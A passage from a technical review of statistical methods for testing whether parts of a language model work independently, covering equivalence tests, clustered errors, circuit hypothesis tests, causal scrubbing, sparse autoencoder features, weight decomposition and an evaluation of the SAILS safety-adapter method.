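| 10 random | 0.0029 | 0.009 |
| 20 random | 0.0071 | below 0.00000001 |
| 50 random | 0.0002 | 0.35 |

Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads are less important than random ones. The result is a good warning against assuming that a head matters because its attention looks meaningful, but the evidence that random heads matter more is weak. Removing 50 random heads did almost no harm, and only one of three earlier random sets had a significant effect. The tiny p-value shows only that one particular set of 20 heads affected the score across the 280 genes. With only one random set of that size, the null-model formula cannot give a p-value below 0.5.

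The reported effect size gives stronger evidence than the p-values alone that removing top-ranked heads does no harm. For the top 50, it implies a 90% interval that extends to a drop of only about 0.005.

However, the score may have been unable to respond to some of the ablations. The baseline of 0.704 matches the score from layer 13's attention. Removing every head in layer 14, or the MLPs in layers 13 to 15, changed the score by exactly 0.0000. This would happen if the score came from layer 13's attention, which nothing later in the network can affect. The attention that best matched the database was also mostly in late layers, so many of the top-ranked heads may have come too late to affect the score.

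Kendiukhov checked that similar interventions changed the model's activations and logits, but such changes can occur after layer 13. A better check is a positive control, an intervention already known to change the outcome through the route being tested. Hypothesis tests for circuits, such as those by Shi and colleagues, also need a positive control, since a circuit can pass just because the test has little power.

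### Correlated prompts

The worked example assumed 100 independent prompts. If they are variations on a few templates, they contain less information. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, gives the standard correction from survey research, the design effect

1 + ρ(*n* − 1)

where *n* is the average number of prompts per group and ρ is the correlation within groups. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

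Suppose the 100 prompts come from ten templates and have a correlation of 0.3 within each template. The design effect is 3.7, so the prompts carry about as much information as 27 independent ones. The 90% interval widens to about −0.30 to 0.34, so it no longer supports "smaller than 0.2". Ignoring the correlation would have led to an unsupported claim of independence.

*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. The correlation between responses to the same prompt was only 0.171, but it produced a design effect of 5.15, so the responses gave about as much information as 1,716 independent ones. The original confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow.

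Testers can avoid this by calculating clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within groups. Miller found that clustered errors were up to three times as large as ordinary ones on a reading test with several questions about each passage. In the experiments on misaligned personas in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) likewise treats the prompt rather than the individual response as the unit of analysis.

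Clustered standard errors are unreliable with few groups. *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, tests designed for a 5% false-alarm rate actually have a rate of 8% to 12%. Writing more templates helps more than generating more prompts from each. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026) reports this limitation in its own experiments, where having only three main families of natural prompts restricted how far the results would generalise.

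### Choosing and testing on the same data

When a search reports the largest of many estimated interactions, that estimate is usually too high. If all 10,296 pairs of heads had a true mean interaction of zero and each estimate had a standard error of 0.1, the largest estimate would typically be about 0.4.

A tester who tries many ways of dividing a network and reports the one with the smallest measured interaction will probably underestimate that interaction, which biases the result toward independence. The equivalence test therefore needs prompts that were not used to choose the division.

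If there are too few prompts for this, the tester can use nested cross-validation. Kendiukhov used it to choose which of Geneformer's 18 layers best predicted the effects of suppressing genes. The method divides the data into five parts, chooses a layer using four of them, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has served as the test. It chose layer 15 every time, and that layer beat a simple correlation between genes by 0.040. But attention did worse than correlation in a separate data set where biologists had activated genes instead of suppressing them, so testing on held-out data corrects for the bias from choosing the best layer only when the inputs are of the same kind.

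### Rare inputs and deliberate attacks

Random testing can also miss rare failures. Suppose a tester removes a proposed module and runs 3,000 independent random trials, and the behaviour that the removal should leave intact never fails. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time, so the tester can be fairly confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. At a million requests a day, there could still be up to 1,000 failures daily.

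The result does not cover inputs chosen to cause failure. A network could fail whenever a prompt contains one particular ten-word phrase, and 3,000 random prompts would almost certainly not include it. An attacker who knows the phrase could cause a failure every time. Random sampling can support the average-case claim that failures are rare on ordinary requests, but it cannot establish the worst-case claim that no request causes a failure.

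*Hidden APIs in Language Models* reports the worst result among several families of prompts, which is stricter than reporting the average but still covers only those families. A stricter test would search for prompts that make the interaction as large as possible. Failing to find a large interaction is useful evidence only if the search is good enough to find one that exists. The tester can check this by training a copy of the network to have a rare interaction and seeing whether the search finds it. A mathematical bound over all inputs would be stronger still, but the bounds available for transformers are far too loose.

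### What a report should state

- the margin, the reason for it and when the tester fixed it;
- whether the claim concerns the average, most prompts or every possible prompt;
- the mean interaction with its 90% interval, and the share of prompts on which the interaction exceeds the margin;
- the number of prompts, the number of independent groups they come from, and the method for calculating standard errors;
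- the minimum detectable effect, and the power of the equivalence test at the chosen margin;
- every comparison the tester ran, including unreported ones, and any correction for their number;
- how the tester chose the components, and which prompts were kept for the final test;
- the null model, the number of randomised versions and the spread of their scores;
- a positive control that shows the outcome can respond to the intervention;
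- where the prompts came from, and whether anyone searched for prompts that cause failure;
- the result for each prompt, so that others can apply a different margin.

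## How evidence from circuits compares

Most published claims about where a language model performs a task rest on circuits rather than interaction tests. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections claimed to be enough to perform the task. Those components need not work separately. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on network internals, many behaviours arise from interactions among components in several layers, and researchers describe these interactions using circuits.

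To call part of a network a module is mainly to claim that nothing outside it changes what it does and that it does little for other behaviours. The usual check of a circuit replaces everything outside the circuit and establishes neither claim. Because the rest of the network does not run normally during the check, its influence on the circuit does not appear. The check also measures only one behaviour, so it cannot show whether the circuit contributes to others.

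*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) distinguishes sufficiency from necessity, which requires that removing the circuit also removes the behaviour. Completeness is stricter than both, because it requires the circuit and the whole network to behave alike whichever components are then removed from both. Testing this would reveal a backup outside the circuit. A full check has to cover every possible subset of components, so researchers usually use weaker tests.

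### Circuits with no component in common

Two circuits can share nothing and still interact. Suppose component A outputs *a*, component B outputs *b*, and the logit margins for two tasks are

task 1: 3*a*(1 − *b*)
task 2: 3*b*

On task 1 prompts, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, and on task 2 prompts these values are swapped. On altered prompts both are 0. If an experimenter keeps only A on a task 1 prompt, the margin is still 3, so A is a perfectly faithful circuit for task 1. For the same reason, B is a perfectly faithful circuit for task 2.

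On a prompt that involves both tasks, *a* and *b* are both 1 and the margin for task 1 is 0. Removing B raises the margin to 3, and removing A as well brings it back to 0, so the interaction is 0 − (0 − 3) = +3. Testing each task on separate prompts would miss this interaction, because A and B are never active together on those prompts. If task 1 were refusal and task 2 were role-play, the model would stop refusing whenever it played a character.

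Circuits for the same task can also interact without sharing anything. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of gate that connections into a component can form. The numbers below are an example with two connections.

| Gate | Margin intact | Without one | Without both | Interaction | Search that finds both connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
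| AND (needs both) | 3 | 0 | 0 | −3 | Noising |
| OR (needs either) | 3 | 3 | 0 | +3 | Denoising |
| ADDER (sums them) | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | Either |

Noising misses OR gates because corrupting one connection has no effect while the other still works. Denoising misses AND gates because restoring one connection has no effect while the other is still corrupted. Most circuit searches use noising and favour small circuits. The smallest faithful circuit needs only one connection from each OR gate, so these searches tend to leave out backup connections.

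Chen and colleagues classified connections in GPT-2 small by running both a noising search and a denoising search. Connections found only by noising count as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER. Removing one or two connections then had roughly the effects shown in the table. On the John-and-Mary task, OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. The labels depend on how many connections each search keeps, since a larger noising circuit makes some additive connections look like AND, so Chen and colleagues kept about the same number from each search.

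Some researchers hope to combine circuits like building blocks, which would be easier if circuits did not interact. *CircuitTree* (2026) cites an earlier result in which two GPT-2 circuits largely kept their abilities after being merged, but notes that such results cover only a few circuits and test only the original tasks. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) found that merged circuits for editing strings could perform some subtasks that neither circuit could perform alone, but sometimes did worse on tasks that one of them could already perform. Both the gains and the losses are evidence of interaction, although some of these circuits also shared many components.

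### Five hypothesis tests for a circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) were the first to apply formal statistical tests to circuits, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They define a circuit as a set of connections between attention heads and MLP layers. To remove a connection, they replace the value it carries with either zero or a value from an altered prompt. The complement keeps only the connections outside the circuit, so a head can belong to both the circuit and its complement.

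| Test | Null hypothesis | Passes if the null is |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The probability that the circuit outscores the model on a prompt is within 0.1 of one half | Not rejected |
| Independence | The complement's scores are statistically independent of the model's | Not rejected |
| Minimality | Removing a given connection changes the score more than removing an irrelevant one does, more than 90% of the time | Not rejected for any connection |
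| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | Rejected |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit at most 90% of the time | Rejected |

All five tests use the 5% significance level. Faithfulness here is the average squared difference between the circuit's score and the model's, so lower values are better.

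The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model. Unlike the equivalence tests used to support a claim of independence, it assumes equivalence and looks for evidence against it, so a circuit passes more easily when the sample is small. A circuit that outscores the model on 3 of 10 prompts passes, with a p-value of 0.44, but at the same rate over 100 prompts it fails, with a p-value of about 0.02.

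The independence test uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which can detect nonlinear relationships that an ordinary correlation misses. For each pair of prompts *i* and *j*, a kernel function converts the difference between the model's two scores into a similarity *K*ᵢⱼ, which is high when the scores are close. The complement's scores give a similarity *L*ᵢⱼ in the same way. After shifting both tables so that every row and column averages zero, a standard estimate is

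HSIC = (1/*n*²) Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ

summed over all pairs of the *n* prompts. The result is high when prompts that get similar scores from the model also get similar scores from the complement. To find the p-value, the tester shuffles the model's scores among the prompts many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a higher HSIC.

This tests the scores only for statistical independence, not for additivity. It can also mislead testers about whether the complement can still do the task. A complement that scored exactly 3 on every prompt would pass despite doing the task well, because a constant is independent of any variable. A complement that could no longer do the task might fail if both it and the model happened to favour common names. Testers should therefore also report the complement's average score.

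To sample irrelevant connections for the minimality test, Shi and colleagues extended the circuit with a random path from input to output, removed one of the new connections and measured the average change in score. They drew 10,000 such connections for the two circuits in GPT-2 small and 1,000 for the others. Because they tested every connection in the circuit, they applied a Bonferroni correction, which makes it harder to prove any one connection unnecessary. A circuit with many connections can therefore pass more easily.

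The last two tests compare the candidate circuit with 100 random circuits built from paths through the network. At these settings, the candidate has to beat at least 96 of them. The tester can make the comparison harder by using larger random circuits. Even so, only the candidate was found by searching for a good circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* addresses this with null models that repeat the whole search on randomised networks.

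### Results for six circuits

Shi and colleagues tested two circuits compiled by Tracr, whose correct parts are known, and four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers. The induction circuit copies what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. The greater-than circuit completes a range of years with a year later than the first.

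| Circuit | Equivalence (share of prompts on which the circuit outscored the model) | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled: reverse a sequence | Pass (identical scores) | Pass (1.00) | Pass |
| Compiled: count a token's share | Pass (identical scores) | Pass (1.00) | Pass |
| Induction, two-layer model | Fail (0.03) | Pass (0.67) | Pass |
| Docstring, four-layer model | Fail (0.10) | Fail (0.01) | Pass |
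| John and Mary, GPT-2 small | Fail (0.24) | Fail (0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | Fail (0.07) | Fail (below 0.001) | Fail |

The caption of the paper's summary table defines a tick as a rejected null hypothesis, which would be a failure in all three tests, but the main text treats ticks as passes. The text must be right, because the compiled circuits have ticks and match their models exactly. The main text counts the docstring circuit as minimal, but an appendix lists only the induction and compiled circuits as minimal and reports that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's connections differed significantly from irrelevant ones.

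Shi and colleagues did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference or dependence. The induction circuit passed the independence test, but this is therefore only weak evidence of independence, especially because the circuit's data set contains only 40 sequences of text. The failures are more informative because they are clear evidence against the circuits that failed.

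The two circuits in GPT-2 small were still significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model. The induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits 30% as large as their models. All four circuits passed the partial necessity test when the random circuits came from each circuit's complement, but the docstring circuit failed when they came from the whole model.

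Both circuits in GPT-2 small also contained unnecessary parts. Shi and colleagues removed connections, starting with the least important. They could drop about 20% of the John-and-Mary circuit and about 50% of the greater-than circuit with little loss of faithfulness. Removing more connections sometimes improved faithfulness in the John-and-Mary circuit, which can happen when some heads make the wrong name more likely.

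### Minimality beyond single connections

A test that removes one connection at a time can make a connection look necessary when it is not. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an example using XOR, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. If two of the inputs always have the same value, they cancel, so removing both never changes the output. Removing only one can change it, so each input looks necessary when tested alone. The strictest of the paper's four definitions of minimality avoids this error by requiring that no smaller circuit is faithful.

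*Circuit Condensation* (2026) retrains models so that a behaviour depends on fewer connections, which makes an exhaustive test practical. The researchers tested 5,952 combinations of connections for 19 circuits small enough to enumerate, and the median number of interacting partners per connection was 7.4. A circuit can therefore pass an exact minimality test and still be far from additive.

### Testing a stated hypothesis by causal scrubbing

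Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, tests a more detailed hypothesis that specifies what each component computes. For example, if a network decides whether either of its first two inputs is greater than 3, the hypothesis could be that component A checks the first input, B checks the second, D combines the two answers, and C is irrelevant.

If this is correct, a tester can take A's activation for the input (5, 6, 7) and replace it with A's activation for (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 in both. C's activation can come from any input. The full method has four steps:

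1. Choose a random input.
2. Work back from the output, replacing each component's activation with one from a random input for which the hypothesis gives the same value.
3. Replace everything the hypothesis calls irrelevant with activations from random inputs.
4. Repeat many times and compare the average performance with that of the intact network.

The replacements come from real inputs instead of zeros or averages because the hypothesis is that a component carries no relevant information, not that the network could work without it.

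Redwood Research applied this to a small transformer that decides whether parentheses are balanced. On a scale where shuffled labels score 0% and the intact model scores 100%, a partial hypothesis preserved 88% of performance, and a more specific one preserved 72%. For induction in a two-layer model, the standard explanation preserved only 35%. Adding more pathways, such as matching three consecutive tokens instead of one, raised this to 86%.

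Causal scrubbing can test part of a claim that a network splits into modules. If the hypothesis is that module A's computation does not use module B's information, the method replaces that information and checks whether performance falls. It makes all the replacements at once, so interactions between them can affect the result.

A false hypothesis can still pass. For example, it might omit components that suppress the right answer, such as the negative name movers. Scrambling these can raise performance and hide the drop caused by the hypothesis's other errors. The method also cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. Buck Shlegeris, one of the post's authors, later commented that he did not really know what the percentages meant and that the results had helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability.

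### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit in a network can pass every test of faithfulness. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They tried every possible circuit and found 85 that reproduced the function perfectly. These circuits had an average of 536 interpretations each, where an interpretation is a way of assigning logic gates to neurons that fits their activations.

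Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including matches for both algorithms. They call this problem non-identifiability, meaning that the criteria do not single out one explanation, even with unlimited data.

Larger networks had more explanations. The median number found by starting from circuits rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. In a bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

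These counts probably overstate the number of different mechanisms, because they include circuits that are not minimal, and some of these may differ only by a connection that does nothing. The networks are also tiny, and it is unclear how much of the problem carries over to language models. Still, an auditor who deletes one faithful circuit cannot assume that no others remain.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether five Pythia language models use different circuits to copy common and rare tokens. They ran an automated search three times on each model for each of four token-frequency bands and a mixed control, which gave 75 circuits. Circuits for different bands had different connections, as they would if the models had a separate mechanism for each band.

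But the connections found for one band also worked on the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The search had apparently selected among interchangeable connections. A tester who finds different circuits for two behaviours should therefore run each circuit on the other behaviour before claiming that they are separate.

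This negative result is more convincing than most because Bayat Makou and colleagues reported the test's power. The test had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. They also ran a positive control on small transformers in which ablation had already shown that two rules used different components, and their method detected the difference.

Researchers have found another source of error in circuit evaluations. Many evaluations keep every outgoing connection from each selected component, instead of only the connections the search chose. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A claim about a circuit therefore has to state whether its parts are whole components or individual connections.

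### Circuits that change with the data

Even when a behaviour has one best circuit, a search may not find it reliably. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard repeated searches on GPT-2 small and two Llama models with about a billion parameters (*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, 2025). They measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's.

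| Change to the prompts | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resample them with replacement (bootstrap) | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| Draw a new data set of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrase them | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Part of the instability comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half the mean, even when the researchers measured the effect exactly, and it often exceeded the mean when they used a fast gradient-based approximation. Averaging the effects and applying a cutoff turns small fluctuations into different circuits.

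The search settings also affect which circuit is found. In one Llama model, two greater-than circuits found with different settings had an overlap of only 0.086, although each circuit's output differed from the model's on about 20% of prompts. A similar comparison on the John-and-Mary task gave 0.071. This is less informative because those circuits differed from the model on about 70% of prompts or more, and there is little reason to expect circuits that do not reproduce the behaviour to resemble each other.

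Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. They caution that instability does not prove a circuit is non-identifiable, since more data or better estimates might reduce it. The tests by Shi and colleagues start from a fixed circuit, so they do not measure how much the circuit found would vary between samples. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers guarantees that a circuit will remain stable under limited changes to the examples.

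Some of the variation may reflect real differences in how the model handles different prompts. Most searches average each connection's effect over all the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that this assumes, without a test, that the model uses one mechanism for all of them. If the model uses one mechanism for half the prompts and another for the rest, the average describes neither mechanism.

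### Using circuits and interaction tests together

Identifying a module requires both an interaction test and a circuit test. Components that do nothing have no interactions, so they would pass an interaction test without being a module. A circuit test can show that components matter, but not that they work independently of the rest of the network. The John-and-Mary circuit, for example, outperforms random circuits but interacts strongly with the other heads.

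| | Circuit tests | Causal scrubbing | Interaction tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is this subset enough for the task, and does removing it matter? | Does the network compute the answer in the stated way? | Does the effect of one part depend on another? |
| Intervention | Replace everything outside the circuit, or the circuit itself | Swap activations wherever the hypothesis allows it | Remove the parts separately and together |
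| Cost | A search for the circuit, then about 100 random circuits for each comparison | Can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis | Four versions of the model for two given parts, but far more to search for interacting parts |
| Meaning of a pass | The circuit meets the chosen criterion on these prompts | The stated information is enough to preserve performance | With an equivalence test, the interaction is within the margin on these prompts |
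| Typical false result | A faithful circuit looks like the only one, although a backup exists | An incomplete hypothesis passes because its errors offset each other | Parts look additive because opposite interactions cancel |

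## How evidence from sparse features and weight components compares

Heads and layers, the usual parts of a circuit, often do several unrelated jobs, so researchers have looked for finer parts in a network's activations or weights. Many of these finer parts seem to have a single meaning, but this does not make them independent modules, because they can still depend heavily on other parts for their effect.

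### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to describe a model's activations as sums of a few directions, called sparse features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write it as two steps:

*f* = σ(*W*ₑₙ꜀*x* + *b*ₑₙ꜀)

*x̂* = *W*_dec *f* + *b*_dec

Here *x* is the activation, *f* lists the strength of each feature, and *x̂* is the reconstruction. The function σ makes most strengths zero and none negative. Each column of *W*_dec is one feature's direction. There are usually far more features than dimensions. One of the SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small had 49,152 features for 768 dimensions, with about 42 active on an average token. Training minimises

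loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ*S*(*f*)

where *S* is a penalty on active features and λ sets its weight. A common variant, TopK, keeps only the *k* strongest features instead of using a penalty.

The SAE's training loss doesn't depend on what later layers do with the activation. Suppose an activation holds two quantities, *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1, along perpendicular directions. An SAE could learn one feature for each and reconstruct the activation perfectly. Now suppose the next layer computes ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), which equals the product *ab*, and the logit margin is three times the result. With both features present the margin is 3, and removing either or both lowers it to 0. The separate drops add up to 6 and the joint drop is 3, so the interaction (the joint drop minus the sum of the separate drops) is −3, even though the features are perpendicular in the activation.

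The interaction can also be in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Suppose earlier layers have already computed the product, and the activation contains 0.1*ab* along a third direction. Later layers multiply this component by 30, so the margin is *a* + *b* + 3*ab*. When *a* and *b* are both 1, the third direction makes up only 0.5% of the activation's squared length, so leaving it out adds little to the SAE's reconstruction error. A tester who replaces the activation with its reconstruction then gets a margin of *a* + *b*, which has no interaction.

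Keeping the unexplained remainder in place does not solve this, because subtracting one feature then lowers the margin from 5 to 4 and subtracting both lowers it to 3, which again looks additive. The interaction appears only if the tester changes the prompt so that *a* and *b* change. The margin is then 0 with neither, 1 with only one of them and 5 with both. Removing features at one layer therefore measures only the interactions that arise after that layer.

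### Splitting and absorption

Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find a model's canonical features, a unique and complete set of indivisible features. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of the added features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries had been incomplete. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in a dictionary of 768.

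An SAE trained on the feature directions of another SAE represented a feature for Albert Einstein as a combination of science, famous people, German and a few others. The features of large dictionaries can therefore often be divided further, although such combinations left about 45% of the variance in the feature directions unexplained.

The choice of dictionary can determine whether a test finds an interaction. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger SAE might learn nine, one for each coloured shape, because then only one is active at a time. If the output depends on colour and shape jointly, the same network has interactions between the six features but none between the nine, because the output can be written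 as a sum with one term for each of the nine.

A related problem is absorption, in which a feature for words that start with L may stay off for "lion" because the feature for "lion" already includes that information. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that when one feature is a special case of a more general one, absorption can lower the sparsity penalty while keeping the reconstruction perfect. Training therefore encourages it. A tester who removed the general feature would find "lion" unaffected and might wrongly conclude that the model has a separate mechanism for that word.

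### Different features from different training runs

SAEs trained on the same data can also learn different features because they start from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched features between runs and counted a pair as shared if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per dictionary, 30% were shared. In Pythia-160M, with 32,000 features per dictionary, 42% were shared. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and a larger number of active features reduced it.

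*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found the same effect of sparsity. About 64% of features were stable with *k* = 64, 56% with *k* = 128 and almost none with *k* = 256. Six statistics from a single run predicted which features were stable with a score of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. A tester can therefore screen features without training many dictionaries.

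In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. A feature from one run had a close match in about 75% of the others on average, but most features either reappeared nearly every time (stable) or almost never did (unstable). Removing unstable features did much less damage than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for how rarely they fire. But the unstable features together spanned a similar subspace in every run, so that subspace is a better candidate for a module than any single direction in it.

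### Useful without being unique

Leask and colleagues argue that SAEs may still be useful despite their finding, and advise researchers to choose the dictionary size that suits the task. Paulo and Belrose similarly call the features a "pragmatically useful decomposition". This is a good defence for many purposes, because a direction can carry information and affect behaviour without being the only possible choice.

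*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) tested features that seemed to matter when a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. On one task, removing nine selected features from a TopK sparse autoencoder (SAE) together lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average. The effect was weaker on the same task with a different type of SAE, where accuracy was 76.5% after removing 25 selected features and 93.4% for the controls.

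The choice of dictionary matters especially for claims of independence, because two features may not interact in one dictionary while features with the same labels interact in another. A tester should repeat the experiment with dictionaries of different sizes and from different training runs, and claim only what holds in all of them.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

SAEs describe what an activation contains, while transcoders are meant to describe a step of the computation. A transcoder is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input using a few active features at a time. In a cross-layer transcoder, features contribute to the outputs of several layers. Researchers use these features to draw attribution graphs, which show how strongly each feature influenced others on a given prompt.

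Neither method tests or trains for independence. The standard training objective rewards accurate prediction with few active features. A transcoder also adds up its features' outputs by design, even if the original layer combined the same information in another way. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that the replacement layer can learn a different internal structure from the model's own.

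An attribution graph scores the links between features but does not show the function that connects them. Suppose one feature computes *a* + *b*, another computes ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), and *a* and *b* are both 1. A common score for a link is the input times the gradient, which is 1 for all four links. The graph looks the same for both features, although *a* and *b* interact only in the ReLU feature. Bushnaq and colleagues add that gradients can understate a link through an attention head whose attention is already concentrated on one token.

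### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights, and tries to do so in a way that each input needs only a few parts. Two methods from 2025, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition and Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, worked mainly on toy models. Bushnaq and colleagues extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, using a method they call adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

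Each part in VPD is a matrix that reads one direction of the activation and writes to another. A second network estimates each part's importance *g*, from 0 to 1, for each token. During training, VPD multiplies each part by a number between *g* and 1 and penalises changes in the model's output. A part with *g* = 0 can be removed, weakened or left unchanged, while a part with *g* = 1 is always left unchanged. The stochastic method draws these numbers at random, and VPD also searches for the combination that changes the output most.

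Any combination of the parts that are unnecessary for an input must be removable, which is stricter than requiring that they can all be removed at once. Suppose part A adds 2 to the margin and part B subtracts 2. Removing both has no effect, but removing either one alone changes the margin by 2, so the training objective treats both as necessary. The same rule discourages using a separate part to memorise each training example, because the unneeded parts would interfere when left on.

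Weight decomposition seems to prevent splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available weight components eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used nearly all the features available to them.

The training objective thus requires independence only for parts that an input does not need, so parts that it does need can interact in any way. Training does not guarantee even this limited independence. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far removing supposedly unneeded parts could change the model's output, using KL divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions. A 20-step search reached 0.83 and a 320-step search reached 40.2, so removing some combinations of these parts changes the output drastically. They do not want complete robustness, because a strong enough search can exploit tiny amounts of noise from inactive parts, but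 they list the present level of robustness as a limitation.

In one small interaction test, they gave the model a prompt with an open angle bracket and removed two parts of the MLP layers that help it predict the closing one. The log-odds in the table are the logarithm of the ratio of the closing bracket's probability to the total probability of all other tokens.

| Parts removed | Probability of closing bracket | Log-odds |
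|---|---|---|
| None | 0.547 | 0.19 |
| Layer 3 part | 0.158 | −1.67 |
| Layer 2 part | 0.243 | −1.14 |
| Both | 0.046 | −3.03 |

Measured in probabilities, the separate losses add up to 0.69 and the joint loss is 0.50, which gives an interaction of −0.19. In log-odds, the figures are 3.19 and 3.22, so the interaction is only +0.03. The effects of the two parts are almost additive on this prompt, and the apparent interaction comes from the probability scale.

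The decomposition also matters for tests that use attention heads as components. In the layer that Bushnaq and colleagues studied most closely, every part that determines where heads attend spanned more than one head. Removing one head may therefore damage several functions without completely removing any of them.

### Networks trained with sparse weights

Another approach is to train a network with most of its weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has few connections. Components then have fewer paths through which to interact, so independence is partly built in. It still has to be tested, because transformer components that share no direct connection can affect each other through the residual stream and layer normalisation. The retrained models in *Circuit Condensation* relied on fewer connections, but those connections still interacted. Results from a sparse network also apply only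 to that network, since an ordinary network with the same abilities may organise them differently.

### Does SAILS show that safety is separable?

SAILS uses sparse features to train models to refuse harmful requests. Wang, Ma and colleagues described the method in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (December 2025). They looked for the features whose average strength differed most between safe and unsafe responses, then used the directions of these features as the starting point for a LoRA adapter, a small trainable addition to the weights. The researchers write that safety-related directions "become readily separable" in feature space.

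SAILS works well for training adapters. Gemma-2-9B responded safely to 99.6% of test prompts with SAILS, compared with 92.4% with an ordinary LoRA adapter and 92.2% after training all the weights. SAILS also did better than both on general benchmarks. But these results do not show that safety is separate from the rest of the model, since a good starting point for training can overlap with many other functions.

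Wang and colleagues prove that an accurate enough SAE can recover the whole safety subspace, but they assume that each concept has its own feature with little cross-talk and that only safety-relevant concepts differ between the two sets of responses. These assumptions already contain much of what the argument is meant to establish. The method they compare the SAE with returns a single average direction, so it cannot recover all of a subspace with several dimensions. The proof does not cover methods that find several directions without an SAE.

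The causal experiment is also limited. Wang and colleagues scaled 50 features in Gemma-2-2B up or down together and measured how toxic the responses were. Scaling the features to 2.5 times their normal strength lowered the toxicity score from 0.42 to 0.28. They did not scale 50 other features for comparison or measure a second behaviour in this experiment. Their examples of safety features include legal regulations and data privacy, which are also relevant to many harmless requests. Some safe responses were incoherent, such as when the trained model answered a question about how to smuggle drugs by asking about the user's favourite superhero.

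The result also depends on dictionary size. In Gemma-2-2B, the safety rate fell from 96.8% with 16,000 features to 94.6% with 65,000. Wang and colleagues suggest that feature splitting may explain the drop.

Joint ablation would test separability more directly. A tester could apply the four-run test to the safety features and a group of arithmetic features, using prompts that involve both refusal and arithmetic. Measuring both behaviours in each run would check the selective claim as well as the additive one. Removing the 50 safety features individually and together would also show whether some compensate when others are removed.

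### Using features as the components in an interaction test

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, show how to run such a test. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and removed 384 random subsets, one at a time, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. They fitted an additive model to 256 of the results and measured the share of variance it failed to predict in the other 128.

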